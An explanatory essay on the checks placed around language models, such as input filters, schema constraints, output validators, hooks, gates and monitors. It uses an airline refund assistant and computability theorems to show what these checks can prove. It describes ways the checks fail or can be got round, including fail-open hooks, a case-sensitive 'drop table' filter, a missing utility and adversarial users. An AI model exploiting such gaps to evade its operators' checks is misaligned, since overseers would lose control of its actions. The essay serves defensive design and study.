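# Deterministic checks around probabilistic models: what they can and cannot guarantee

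## The model, the surfaces around it and the meaning of a guarantee

A deterministic check is an ordinary computer program that inspects the input or output of a language model and gives the same verdict every time it receives the same material in the same state. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, compose text through a long series of random draws, and nobody can yet prove in general what one of them will write. Companies that build on these models therefore put checks around them, such as a filter on incoming messages, a fixed layout for the answer, or a program that stops a payment before the money moves. Some of what these checks achieve can be proved mathematically, and much of the rest is measured by counting errors.

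### How a language model produces text

A program called the tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the reply reaches its length limit.

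Operators can reshape the probabilities before the draw. The usual control is the temperature T, which enters the formula as a divisor:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The flight was": "cancelled", "delayed" and "full", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes two controls that exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. In the example, either k = 2 or p = 0.9 would exclude "full". Without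 such a cutoff, the formula gives every token a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model produces only text, but some of that text can name a function and its arguments, such as a flight search with a destination and a date. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the function, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. OpenAI's developer guide *structured outputs* gives the example of an assistant that queries a database to help customers with their orders. The same mechanism can send email, delete files or pay out money.

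### The surfaces, in the order a request meets them

A hypothetical airline has a refund assistant. When a passenger writes in, the assistant looks up the booking with one tool and returns three fields: a booking number, a refund amount and a reason. A second tool pays the refund. The airline rents the model from a provider and cannot alter it, but it can configure several places around the model, called surfaces.

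The first is the prompt, which joins the airline's standing instructions to the passenger's message. The provider may add its own text. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs*, when a request specifies a fixed output format, the company's service inserts an extra system prompt describing the format to its model, Claude.

The settings, such as temperature and the length limit, come next. Operators have less freedom to change them than older tutorials suggest. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's temperature on Amazon's cloud service must be 1.0 or left unset, and the service does not support top-k for this model. An airline using the model through AWS therefore cannot select greedy decoding.

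An input filter inspects the passenger's message before the model processes it. The airline's filter might reject messages that contain a card number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows such filters through hooks, which are scripts attached to fixed points in the agent's cycle. Anthropic's *hooks guide* explains how to attach them, including at the point just after a user submits a prompt.

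A decoding constraint can remove, at each step of generation, every token that would break a required format. The operator writes the format as a schema, a formal description of the fields and their types, and the provider compiles it into a grammar. Anthropic's version guarantees that the output matches the schema, apart from some listed exceptions. A safety refusal overrides the schema, a reply that hits the length limit may be cut off, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. The capitalization change raises no error, so a program that uses case-sensitive comparison can fail on a reply that looks normal.

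An output validator can test the finished reply for things that the decoding constraint could not enforce. If the airline caps refunds at 500, Anthropic's decoding constraint cannot enforce the cap, because the service does not support numerical limits in schemas. Most of Anthropic's software libraries move the limit to the field's description, which is part of the model's input, and some of them then check the reply against the original limit in code. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values in the schema itself, except for fine-tuned models, so the same business rule can sit on different surfaces at different providers.

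Later still, a gate receives a proposed action, such as the call to the payment tool, and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Claude Code has a hook point for this too, immediately before each tool call. The sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach, so it limits the damage when the gate lets something bad through. The log doesn't prevent anything, but it helps whoever investigates afterwards. In one of Anthropic's examples, a logging hook records every shell command, including commands that another hook blocks, because all the hooks for an event finish running before Claude Code combines their results.

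### Instructions, checks and training

The cap of 500 appears twice in Anthropic's scheme, once as a phrase in the field's description and once as a comparison in code. The phrase is an instruction that makes an amount of 700 less likely by changing the text from which the model computes its probabilities. The code checks the amount and returns "no" when it receives 700. *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) makes the same distinction: "A prompt, however, is not a command." For actions that must always happen, Anthropic recommends hooks "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them".

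Suppose a well-written instruction cuts the share of replies with refunds above the cap from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Over a million replies, about a hundred refunds would still exceed the cap. A working code check that compares each refund with the cap would let none through, whatever the model's probabilities.

Some filters look like checks but behave more like instructions. Claude Code, for example, also accepts hooks in which a Claude model evaluates a condition. Anthropic suggests them for decisions that "require judgment rather than deterministic rules". The model's verdict is itself probabilistic and can be wrong.

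Unlike these other interventions, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, and so shifts the probabilities for every prompt. It can make a model much less likely to invent refund reasons, though how much less has to be measured, and the result is still a set of probabilities. The airline also has little control over training. O'Neill and Joshi et al. both point out that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. After such an update, the airline's old measurements of the model may no longer hold, but the comparison with 500 works exactly as before.

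### Sound, permissive and exact

A check enforces a policy, which *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines as the set of forbidden outputs. The paper defines a "guard" as any computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for block or 0 for pass, so a learned judge can count as one. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, permissive if it passes every allowed one, and exact if it does both. It is trivial to make a guard sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything.

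Whether a check is sound depends on the policy it is judged against. Anthropic's hooks guide contains a short script that blocks any command containing the words "drop table", the instruction that deletes a table from a database. The script is exact for the policy "no command contains this phrase in lower case", but its author presumably meant that the agent must not delete tables. The script is not sound for that policy because it lets through the same instruction in capitals, which databases also accept. It is not permissive either, because it blocks a harmless search for the phrase in old files. The difference between the rule as written and the rule as meant is called the specification gap, and a proof about the written rule does not narrow it.

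A guarantee is a statement that holds in every case its assumptions cover. Amer and colleagues ask anyone who offers an assurance to separate proved guarantees from measured reliability and from untested expectation. "The validator rejects every amount above 500" is a proved guarantee, provided the validator runs and no reply bypasses it. "The assistant gives the right reason in 98% of cases" would be measured reliability, and it holds only for messages like those tested.

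The assumption that the check runs may be false. If a check breaks, it can fail open, letting the action go ahead, or fail closed, refusing it. Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. Exit code 2 blocks the action, but with any other error code the action proceeds and the transcript shows a notice. The unofficial guide at claude.nagdy.me describes a newer setting, onFailure, that lets an operator make a failed hook block instead. That setting would still miss some failures, such as one in the "drop table" script, which uses the utility jq to extract the command. On a machine without jq, the extraction yields an empty string, the search finds nothing in it, and the script ends with exit code 0, which means "no objection". Failing open makes a check unsound. Failing closed avoids this but makes the check less permissive, which for the airline would mean a morning without refunds.

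### Form, agreement with a record, and truth

Suppose the passenger overslept and missed a flight that left on time, and the airline's assistant returns this:

`{"booking_number": "QX7M2P", "refund_amount": 212.40, "reason": "The airline cancelled the flight."}`

The form is valid because all three fields are present, the amount is a number below the cap, and the reason is a string. A schema check verifies only this, so it would pass with any string as the reason.

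A second program can compare the reply with a trusted record, meaning data the model cannot write. The booking number QX7M2P and the fare of 212.40 both match the bookings database. The reason is harder to check. If the schema restricted it to a short list of codes, a program could compare the code for "cancelled by airline" with the flight's status and reject the reply. If the reason is a free sentence, someone or something has to interpret it first. If the assistant had written that the passenger was in hospital, the airline would have no record to check.

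The third property one might want to certify is truth, which requires more than agreement with the record. If a clerk had entered the flight as cancelled by mistake, the false reason would still pass the record check. An exact check of form is often easy to build. Amer and colleagues note that a simple automaton can test a text for banned phrasings in as many steps as the text has characters, but no exact check exists for truth in general, even within arithmetic.

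OpenAI warns that outputs in the correct structure "can still contain mistakes", and that the structure can help to cause them. The model always tries to fill in the schema, so it may invent values when a message is unrelated to the schema. For example, a passenger who writes to the refund assistant about a lost suitcase could receive an invented booking number and amount. OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt what to return when the input does not fit, but the model may not follow that instruction. The airline can also allow each field to be empty, as OpenAI's schemas permit. This gives the model a valid way to return nothing, but does not force it to do so.

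### Temperature zero and repeatable output

Removing random sampling often doesn't make a model's replies repeatable in practice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt yields the same reply. But O'Neill cites measurements by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs on hosted models with their settings fixed for determinism.

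The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Most such differences are tiny and change nothing. But Joshi and colleagues describe a recipe that could continue with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. If a slight change in rounding swaps their order, greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and everything after it may differ.

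The order of additions can change from run to run because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The server would return the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only their own request. O'Neill repeats a common alternative explanation, that graphics processors (GPUs) run thousands of threads in parallel and add up results in whatever order the threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits each time. It also notes that a language model's forward pass, the computation of the next token's probabilities, normally contains no operations whose result depends on which thread finishes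 first.

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition for each request regardless of how many others share the batch. To test them, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different completions. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the new kernels, all thousand were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the group behind the SGLang serving software, reports a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, and makes sampling repeatable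 at temperatures above zero.

These results weaken O'Neill's claim that exact repeatability at scale is "practically infeasible", but only for an operator who controls the whole installation. The Thinking Machines kernels do not guarantee the same bits on a different GPU or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, found that changing the number or version of GPUs, or the batch size, can significantly alter responses. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, were affected most, because an early rounding difference can change more of the text that follows. An airline that rents its model has little control over the GPUs, software or batch size.

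Repeatable output helps with debugging and audits because an engineer can reproduce the exact reply that went wrong, but it has no bearing on whether the reply is right. A deterministic server could tell the passenger who overslept that the airline cancelled the flight every time, while the 80 varying Feynman completions split over two phrases that are both true. Joshi and colleagues go further and argue against determinism as a default, partly because one fixed answer per prompt hides the rare bad ones that repeated sampling would expose. This is a fair warning about testing, since a greedy run of the refund prompt shows only one path through the model's distribution, and passengers will get others too if the live service samples at temperature 1. The checks around the model don't need its output to be repeatable, because a comparison with 500 gives the right result for whatever amount it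 receives.

### An architecture built on this division

O'Neill's paper is an attempt to turn the division between model and check into a general design with four components. The "probabilistic engine" is the language model, which keeps no memory between calls. The "state registry" holds the databases and documents. The "deterministic orchestrator" is the ordinary code that runs the business process. The "model encapsulator" is the only component that communicates with the model. It tests each output against a schema or other contract. If an output fails, the encapsulator blocks it and follows fixed rules on whether to try again, up to a limit of, for example, three attempts. After the last failure it raises an error, and the orchestrator halts the process and stores the evidence in an audit ledger for a person to review.

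The design also requires ordinary code to process any data it can handle, so that the model receives only the fragments that need interpretation. For the airline, a program could copy two of the three fields, the booking number and the fare, from the database. The model would then write only the reason, which is the one field whose content no schema can verify.

O'Neill's worked example is an agent that repairs data pipelines. When a supplier changes its file format without warning, the model writes a new parser, a program that reads the format. The encapsulator runs the parser in a sandbox. If the parser crashes, the encapsulator sends the error message to the model in a fresh session and asks for another version. If it runs, a second test checks whether the parsed data make sense given the supplier's documentation. The encapsulator sends both to the same model, again in a fresh session,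 and the model returns pass or fail.

So the test of meaning is itself a call to the model. This fits poorly with O'Neill's own case against self-correction, which rests on findings by Huang and colleagues that models struggle to repair their reasoning without something external to check it against. The sandbox fills that role for syntax. The documentation partly fills it for meaning, but a model that misread it while writing the parser may misread it the same way while judging the result. The retry limit guarantees that the loop ends, but not that it produces a correct parser. If every candidate parser is wrong and the judge independently accepts each with probability q, the chance that it accepts one within n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or about 14% for a q of 5% and three attempts. O'Neill reports no measurements, so the true q is unknown. When a parser passes, the orchestrator opens a pull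 request, a proposal to merge the new code, so a person reviewing it may still notice swapped columns before the parser goes into service.

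## Theorems on checking finished text

The judge in O'Neill's repair loop can approve a wrong parser because it is a language model. A better judge would be an ordinary program that always judges any finished text correctly. Such a program is easy to write for some policies, but for others, results that logicians proved in the 1930s imply that no such program can exist. Several recent papers apply those results to language models.

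### Decidability and the halting problem

A policy is decidable if a single algorithm can correctly label any string of characters "forbidden" or "allowed" and always finishes, even if slowly. A policy that forbids finitely many strings is always decidable, because a program can store them in a list and look each string up, so undecidability can arise only when a policy forbids infinitely many strings.

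The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when started on a given input. Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop later.

The *Turing Machines* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof by contradiction that no program can always determine whether another program will stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H is wrong either way. If D stops, H must have returned "runs forever", and if D loops, H must have returned "stops". So H cannot exist. Alan Turing's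 1936 paper dealt with a slightly different question, whether a machine that is supposed to print digits forever will keep printing them, but the halting version is better known today.

Mathematicians use one undecidable problem to find others by reduction. A reduction is a mechanical way to translate every case of the old problem into a case of the new one, so any program that solved the new problem would also solve the old one. Since no program can solve the old problem, none can solve the new one.

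### When an exact check exists

Amer and colleagues use these ideas to determine when a guard, their term for a computable check on outputs, can be exact. They model a language model as a generator G, a program that takes a prompt u and a seed r and returns an output G(u, r). The seed stands for all the random draws, so the same prompt with a different seed can give a different reply. They call the generator full if every finite string is its output for at least one prompt and seed. Their first theorem holds for any full generator and has two parts:

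- A policy has an exact guard if it is decidable, and only then.
- For an undecidable policy, any guard misjudges an infinite number of outputs. A sound guard must block an infinite number of allowed outputs, and a permissive guard must let through an infinite number of forbidden ones.

One direction of the first part follows directly. If an algorithm can decide whether any given output satisfies the policy, a guard can run it on each output and block those that don't.

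For the other direction, suppose that F is an exact guard and we want to know whether a string w is forbidden. F takes both a prompt and an output, and exactness guarantees a correct verdict only when the prompt can produce the output. To find a prompt that can produce w, we go through all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order, run the generator on each, and stop at the first pair that yields w. This search may take a very long time, but it always ends because the generator is full. We then run F on that prompt and w, and its verdict must be correct. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

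The second part is proved by contradiction. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could list them and reverse the verdict on each, and the patched guard would decide an undecidable policy. The guard must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all its mistakes are allowed outputs that it blocks, while a permissive guard's mistakes are all forbidden outputs that it passes. An operator can keep adding exceptions as users report errors, but no finite list of exceptions will make the guard exact.

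The theorem still holds when the guard is a learned judge or uses randomness. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, every guard that uses coin tosses is wrong with probability at least one half on some output. If the probability of error were always below one half, a program could check every possible sequence of tosses, which takes finite time when the guard always halts, and return the more probable verdict. That program would be an exact guard, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy.

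If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary guard whether that guard is sound. The proof uses a guard that passes a text exactly when a chosen program halts within as many steps as the text has characters. If the program never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If it does halt, the guard passes every sufficiently long text, including some forbidden ones. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem. Auditors can still prove that particular guards are sound, such as one that compares a refund amount with 500.

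### From banned phrases to arithmetic

Whether an exact guard exists therefore depends on the policy. Banned phrases are the easy case, and exact rules for them can take some account of context. For instance, the airline could forbid the word "refund" unless "request" comes immediately after it. Other rules, such as one requiring every opening bracket to have a matching closing bracket, are also decidable, but checking them requires a program that tracks how deeply the brackets are nested.

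Checking whether text is true is harder, even in mathematics. Amer and colleagues consider sentences about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, built from addition, multiplication, comparison and logical terms such as "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". A policy that forbids all the false sentences of this kind and allows all the true ones is undecidable.

The reason is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which implies that no machine can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without also listing false ones. But an exact guard would make such a list possible, because a program could generate every sentence in turn and print those the guard passed. Adding axioms to an incomplete theory of arithmetic does not solve the problem. According to the entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every extension of such a theory that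 is still a formal system is incomplete too.

No program can eventually flag every false sentence and never flag a true one, even if it is allowed to run forever on the true ones. If one could, putting "not" in front of each flagged sentence would produce a list of all the true sentences, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The result depends on combining multiplication with statements about all numbers. A program can check 17 × 23 = 391 by doing the multiplication. Around 1930, Mojżesz Presburger showed that statements about all numbers are decidable if they use addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide, for example, whether every number equals n + n or n + n + 1 for some number n. The time it needs can grow at least doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so the algorithm is not always practical. Gödel's limit does not prevent a program from checking the totals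 on an airline's invoice or a proof that someone else supplies.

### What a program will do when it runs

Agents often write code, and an airline may want to know what a script will do before running it. Suppose the airline's policy forbids any script that would ever delete the bookings table. Searching each script for the delete instruction would not be an exact check, because a script can contain the instruction without ever reaching it, or assemble it from pieces while running. An exact check would have to determine the script's behavior from its text.

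A reduction from the halting problem shows that no program can do this for all scripts. Suppose a program C could, and take any program e.

1. Write a new script that first runs e on e's own text, in isolation, so that nothing outside the script changes.
2. Add a second instruction that deletes the bookings table if the run of e ever ends.
3. Give the script to C without running it.

The script deletes the table exactly when e halts on its own text, so e halts if C answers "forbidden" and runs forever if C answers "allowed". A program can write the script by pasting e into a template, so C would solve this form of the halting problem, which the earlier proof showed is impossible.

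Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, extends the same argument from deletion to any policy that depends only on what programs do, as long as it forbids some programs and allows others. The deletion policy allows a script that does nothing, but some policies forbid such a script, such as a rule that every script must write a log entry. Under that rule, the second instruction becomes "write the log entry", and C passes the script exactly when e halts.

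Rice's original theorem concerns the result that a program returns when it halts. But a script could delete the table and then run forever without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the sequence of actions that a program performs. Their version also shows that anyone can confirm a harmful script is harmful by running it in a simulation until the harmful action occurs, but no program can eventually confirm every safe script as safe without also approving some harmful ones.

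These ideas predate language models. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can determine in general whether a program is a virus. In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that a check on a program's text can exactly enforce a property only if the property is decidable. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They distinguish semantic rules, which concern what a text means or does, from syntactic rules, such as a ban on slurs from a fixed list. They show that semantic rules about programs are undecidable. Amer and colleagues credit that paper with half of the first part of their own theorem, for this one class of policies.

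Restrictions on the scripts can make the policy decidable again. If each script must halt within a number of steps that a program can calculate from its text, the check can run it for that long in a simulation. The restriction has to limit what the scripts can compute, so requiring the agent to put its script in a particular field of a schema would not help. The check can also monitor the script's actions instead of its text. A monitor that can stop each action just before it happens does not need to predict the script's behavior.

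### What a message will lead someone to do

Some messages cause harm through the actions of the person who reads them. Amer and colleagues model this case with a recipient who can receive any program as a message and will carry it out exactly, however long that takes. Deciding whether a message leads such a recipient to a harmful action is at least as hard as deciding whether a program performs one, so it is also undecidable.

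Few recipients are like this. A clerk at the airline who received a million lines of instructions would make mistakes or stop before the end. Amer and colleagues say that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion", and that an agent does not fit the description merely because it reads documents and can fall for instructions hidden in them. The case matters mainly when the recipient is a machine that executes whatever it receives, which is nearly the same as the case of programs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a filter can recognize manipulative messages to people.

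### Limits on length

The theorem assumes a full generator, but no deployed model is full, because every service limits reply length. A limit makes the set of possible replies finite, so the set of forbidden replies is finite too. Every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists for every length limit, even if the policy is undecidable in general.

A check that exists in principle may be impossible to build in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens, far more than any computer could store in a table. For some policies, a short program can replace the table, as with the refund cap. For others, a short program may not exist, or nobody may know how to find one.

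Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take a length limit n and produce the exact guard for that limit. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because a program could check a 300-character string, for example, by generating the guard for n = 300 and running it. A team might still build an exact guard for one limit, but no general method would produce the guards for all longer limits.

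The theorem rules out a general method, but it does not show that a given bounded system lacks an exact guard. It does mean that no vendor can keep a promise to enforce every well-defined policy perfectly. Glukhov and colleagues similarly concede that Rice's theorem, which they use, does not strictly apply to real computers with limited memory, but they cite decades of work on malware detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice.

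*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter for harmful prompts exists, and that filtering outputs can be computationally intractable. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every possible prompt.

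### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The theorem is about the number of strings, and we can infer little from that number about how often users will meet an error. For example, there are infinitely many messages longer than a million characters, but an airline might never receive one. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any policy, even an undecidable one, there is a sound guard whose chance of blocking an allowed output is below 0.1%. The guard uses a finite list of strings that covers 99.9% of the probability. It passes the allowed strings on the list and blocks everything else. The 0.1% can be made as small as one likes.

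Someone still has to determine which strings on the list are allowed. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every list, because a list could consist of any single string. People may be able to do it for a particular list, or they may train a classifier that is usually right, though how often it is right has to be measured.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make the same point about models. They respond to a theorem by Xu and colleagues on hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements by a language model. Strengthening that theorem, they show that acceptable answers can be assigned to questions in such a way that every computable model fails on infinitely many questions. They then prove that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long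 the inputs tend to be, can make the probability of failure as small as desired. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations people encounter must come from the data or the algorithms, and that computability theory cannot explain them. That seems right, although their theorem is no evidence that any existing model has had enough data.

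A low average is less reassuring when someone is looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, ασλ, where α is the probability that the user is an adversary, σ is the probability that this adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that follows. Suppose one in a thousand of the airline's users tries to extract a false promise of compensation, half of those users succeed, and each success costs at least 400. The expected loss is then at least 0.2 per conversation, or 200,000 over a million conversations, even if the guard almost never errs with ordinary passengers. If the guard is sound, σ is zero, but a σ of zero doesn't show that the guard is sound, since it may stop one adversary and fail against another.

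### Facts that change

A check that receives only the text cannot reliably verify most of what an airline's assistant tells passengers, for a simpler reason than undecidability. The sentence "Flight 212 is leaving on time today" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. The check gets the same input on both days and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong on one of them. Including the passenger's question in the input does not help if the question is also the same.

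This argument does not depend on the theory of computation. It applies even to a single sentence of about six words, and to every function of the text, computable or not, so limiting the text's length or using a faster computer does not help. It also applies to a learned judge whose only input is the text. If the judge passes the sentence with probability q, it errs with probability q on Tuesday, when the sentence should fail, and 1 − q on Monday, when it should pass, so its probability of error is at least one half on at least one of those days.

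Adding a date to the sentence, as in "Flight 212 left on time on December 7, 2026," stops its truth from changing from day to day. In principle, a table of all the true sentences of this form then exists, much as an exact guard exists for replies of limited length. But nobody can fill in the table from the sentences themselves, because that takes a record of what happened to the flight, which the airline has to find out and write down.

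The theorems above deliberately leave out this difficulty. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, and Suzuki and colleagues ignore changes in the acceptable answers over time. Both choices are reasonable for studying computation, but they mean a policy can be decidable in this sense and still be useless for checking whether a flight is on time.

A check on facts about the world therefore needs another input, the current state of a trusted record. The check can be deterministic and give the same text different verdicts on Monday and Tuesday, because the record may have changed. A pass shows that the text agreed with the record at the time of the check. If a reply passes at 9:00 and the airline delays the flight at 9:05, the reply can mislead a passenger who reads it at 9:10.

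### Errors in the model itself

Models' statements need checking because some are false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why certain models must make false statements, even when the training data contain no falsehoods and the world does not change. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday.

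The argument concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala apply a similar idea to language models, comparing how often a model generates whole pieces of information with how often they occur in natural text. Training a model to predict text well pushes it toward calibration. A calibrated model must assign some probability to facts it has not seen, because new text often contains them. But it cannot distinguish these facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that are equally plausible, so much of that probability goes to falsehoods.

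To estimate how much, Kalai and Vempala use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which they call MF. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. In the simplest version of their result, with probability at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

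The last two terms are usually small, because there are far more possible falsehoods than facts and training sets are large. If half of the lunch reports in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunch reports it generates.

Kalai and Vempala stress that the bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Further training after the first stage can reduce hallucination but makes the model less calibrated. The bound also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

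Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. The problem depends on how often the model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. Suppose that there are at most K facts and U statements outside the training data, each equally likely to be a fact. Then each has at most a K/U chance of being one, so if K is far smaller than U, nearly everything new that the model produces will be false. More training data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model still innovates. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid the problem but be of little use.

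The theory depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which excludes a model that can infer new truths from old ones or look them up. As Das and Srivastava point out, a "fact" in this framework is a statement that occurs in the source of the training data, so a false sentence in Wikipedia would count as a fact for a model trained on Wikipedia. The theory therefore measures agreement with a source, as a record check does.

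The prospects are better when the source is available at the time of the reply. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear statistical argument for why a model must misreport a document it has been given, since anyone who can verify the output against the document can filter out the mistakes. The refund assistant is largely in this position, because the passenger's booking was never in its training data but is in the airline's database.

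### Three questions for policymakers

Amer and colleagues argue that nobody should promise a perfect guardrail in general, but that people must still manage the risks even though perfection is impossible. They ask anyone who proposes a system or a restriction three questions.

Amer and colleagues first ask what exactly is being assured. A regulator can require outright that no refund field ever contains more than 500. Requiring that the assistant never mislead passengers is different because it concerns meaning and effect. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a requirement as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

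Amer and colleagues next ask what we might lose by restricting the output. An airline could prevent false statements about cancellations by blocking every reply that mentions one, but a stranded passenger might need that information. Suppose a safety guarantee also required the guard to pass every allowed reply whose absence could do harm. If any allowed reply could turn out to be one of these, the guard would have to pass all allowed replies and block all forbidden ones. By the theorem, no guard can do this for an undecidable policy on a full generator. It may still be possible to guarantee that at least one reply serving each need gets through. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is only about how many strings are blocked and does not show that any of them is valuable. They argue that people who impose a filter should have to check whether it blocks anything valuable.

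The last question is "Who can question and repair the system?" Amer and colleagues want identifiable people and institutions with enough information, time and authority to challenge the outcomes, revise the policy or suspend the system. The airline would need someone who regularly reads both the blocked replies and the complaints and is allowed to turn the assistant off, not just someone who clicks "approve" on each refund.

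## Theorems on checking actions before they happen

A gate in front of the airline's database can stop any script from deleting the bookings table, even though Rice's theorem rules out predicting every such deletion from the script's text. The gate receives each instruction before the database carries it out and refuses any that would delete the table.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

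Amer and colleagues prove this with a theorem about monitors, their term for gates that check the actions of a running program. A program's trace is the sequence of actions it has performed so far. A policy is a set of forbidden finite traces. It must not include the empty trace, since a program that has done nothing has broken no rule. It must include every continuation of a forbidden trace, so a program cannot make up for a violation later. Before each action, the monitor computes from the trace so far whether to allow the action or stop the program. An exact monitor stops the program if and only if the next action would turn an allowed trace into a forbidden one.

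An exact monitor exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If an algorithm can decide whether a trace is forbidden, the monitor can run it before each action. Conversely, suppose an exact monitor exists and we want to know whether a trace of forty actions is forbidden. We give the monitor the actions one at a time. If it allows all forty, the trace is allowed, and if it blocks any of them, the trace is forbidden. This procedure always finishes, so the policy is decidable. For an undecidable policy, every sound monitor cuts short infinitely many allowed traces, and every permissive monitor lets infinitely many forbidden traces run to the end.

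A program can check any finite list of actions for a deletion of the bookings table. The policy "never delete the bookings table" is therefore decidable for traces, so an exact monitor exists.

However, the monitor may stop a script only after it has done part of its work. Suppose a script copies the bookings to a new table, deletes the old table and then gives the new table the old one's name. The monitor stops the script after the copying, before the deletion, and someone has to clean up the half-finished job. A successful run also doesn't show that the script is safe, because different data may lead it to the deletion next time.

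The gate must also be placed where it receives the actions it is meant to check. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, point out that a monitor can intervene only if it can predict at least the program's next step. This is easy for an agent's tool calls, because a tool call is only text until an ordinary program runs it. But if the tool call is "run this script", a gate on tool calls receives only that request, not the instructions inside the script. To stop the deletion in that case, the airline needs a gate at the database or the operating system.

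### When the harm is in a message

Checking actions loses its advantage over checking text when the forbidden action is sending a certain kind of text. Suppose the airline forbids its assistant from sending passengers false statements. The gate can stop any email before it is sent, but it has to determine which ones contain false statements.

Amer and colleagues show that a monitor for delivered text is no more powerful than a check on finished text. If a program writes a string and then delivers it, the resulting trace is forbidden exactly when the string is. An exact monitor could therefore be used to decide which strings are forbidden. If that question is undecidable, as it is when the policy forbids false sentences of arithmetic, no exact monitor exists.

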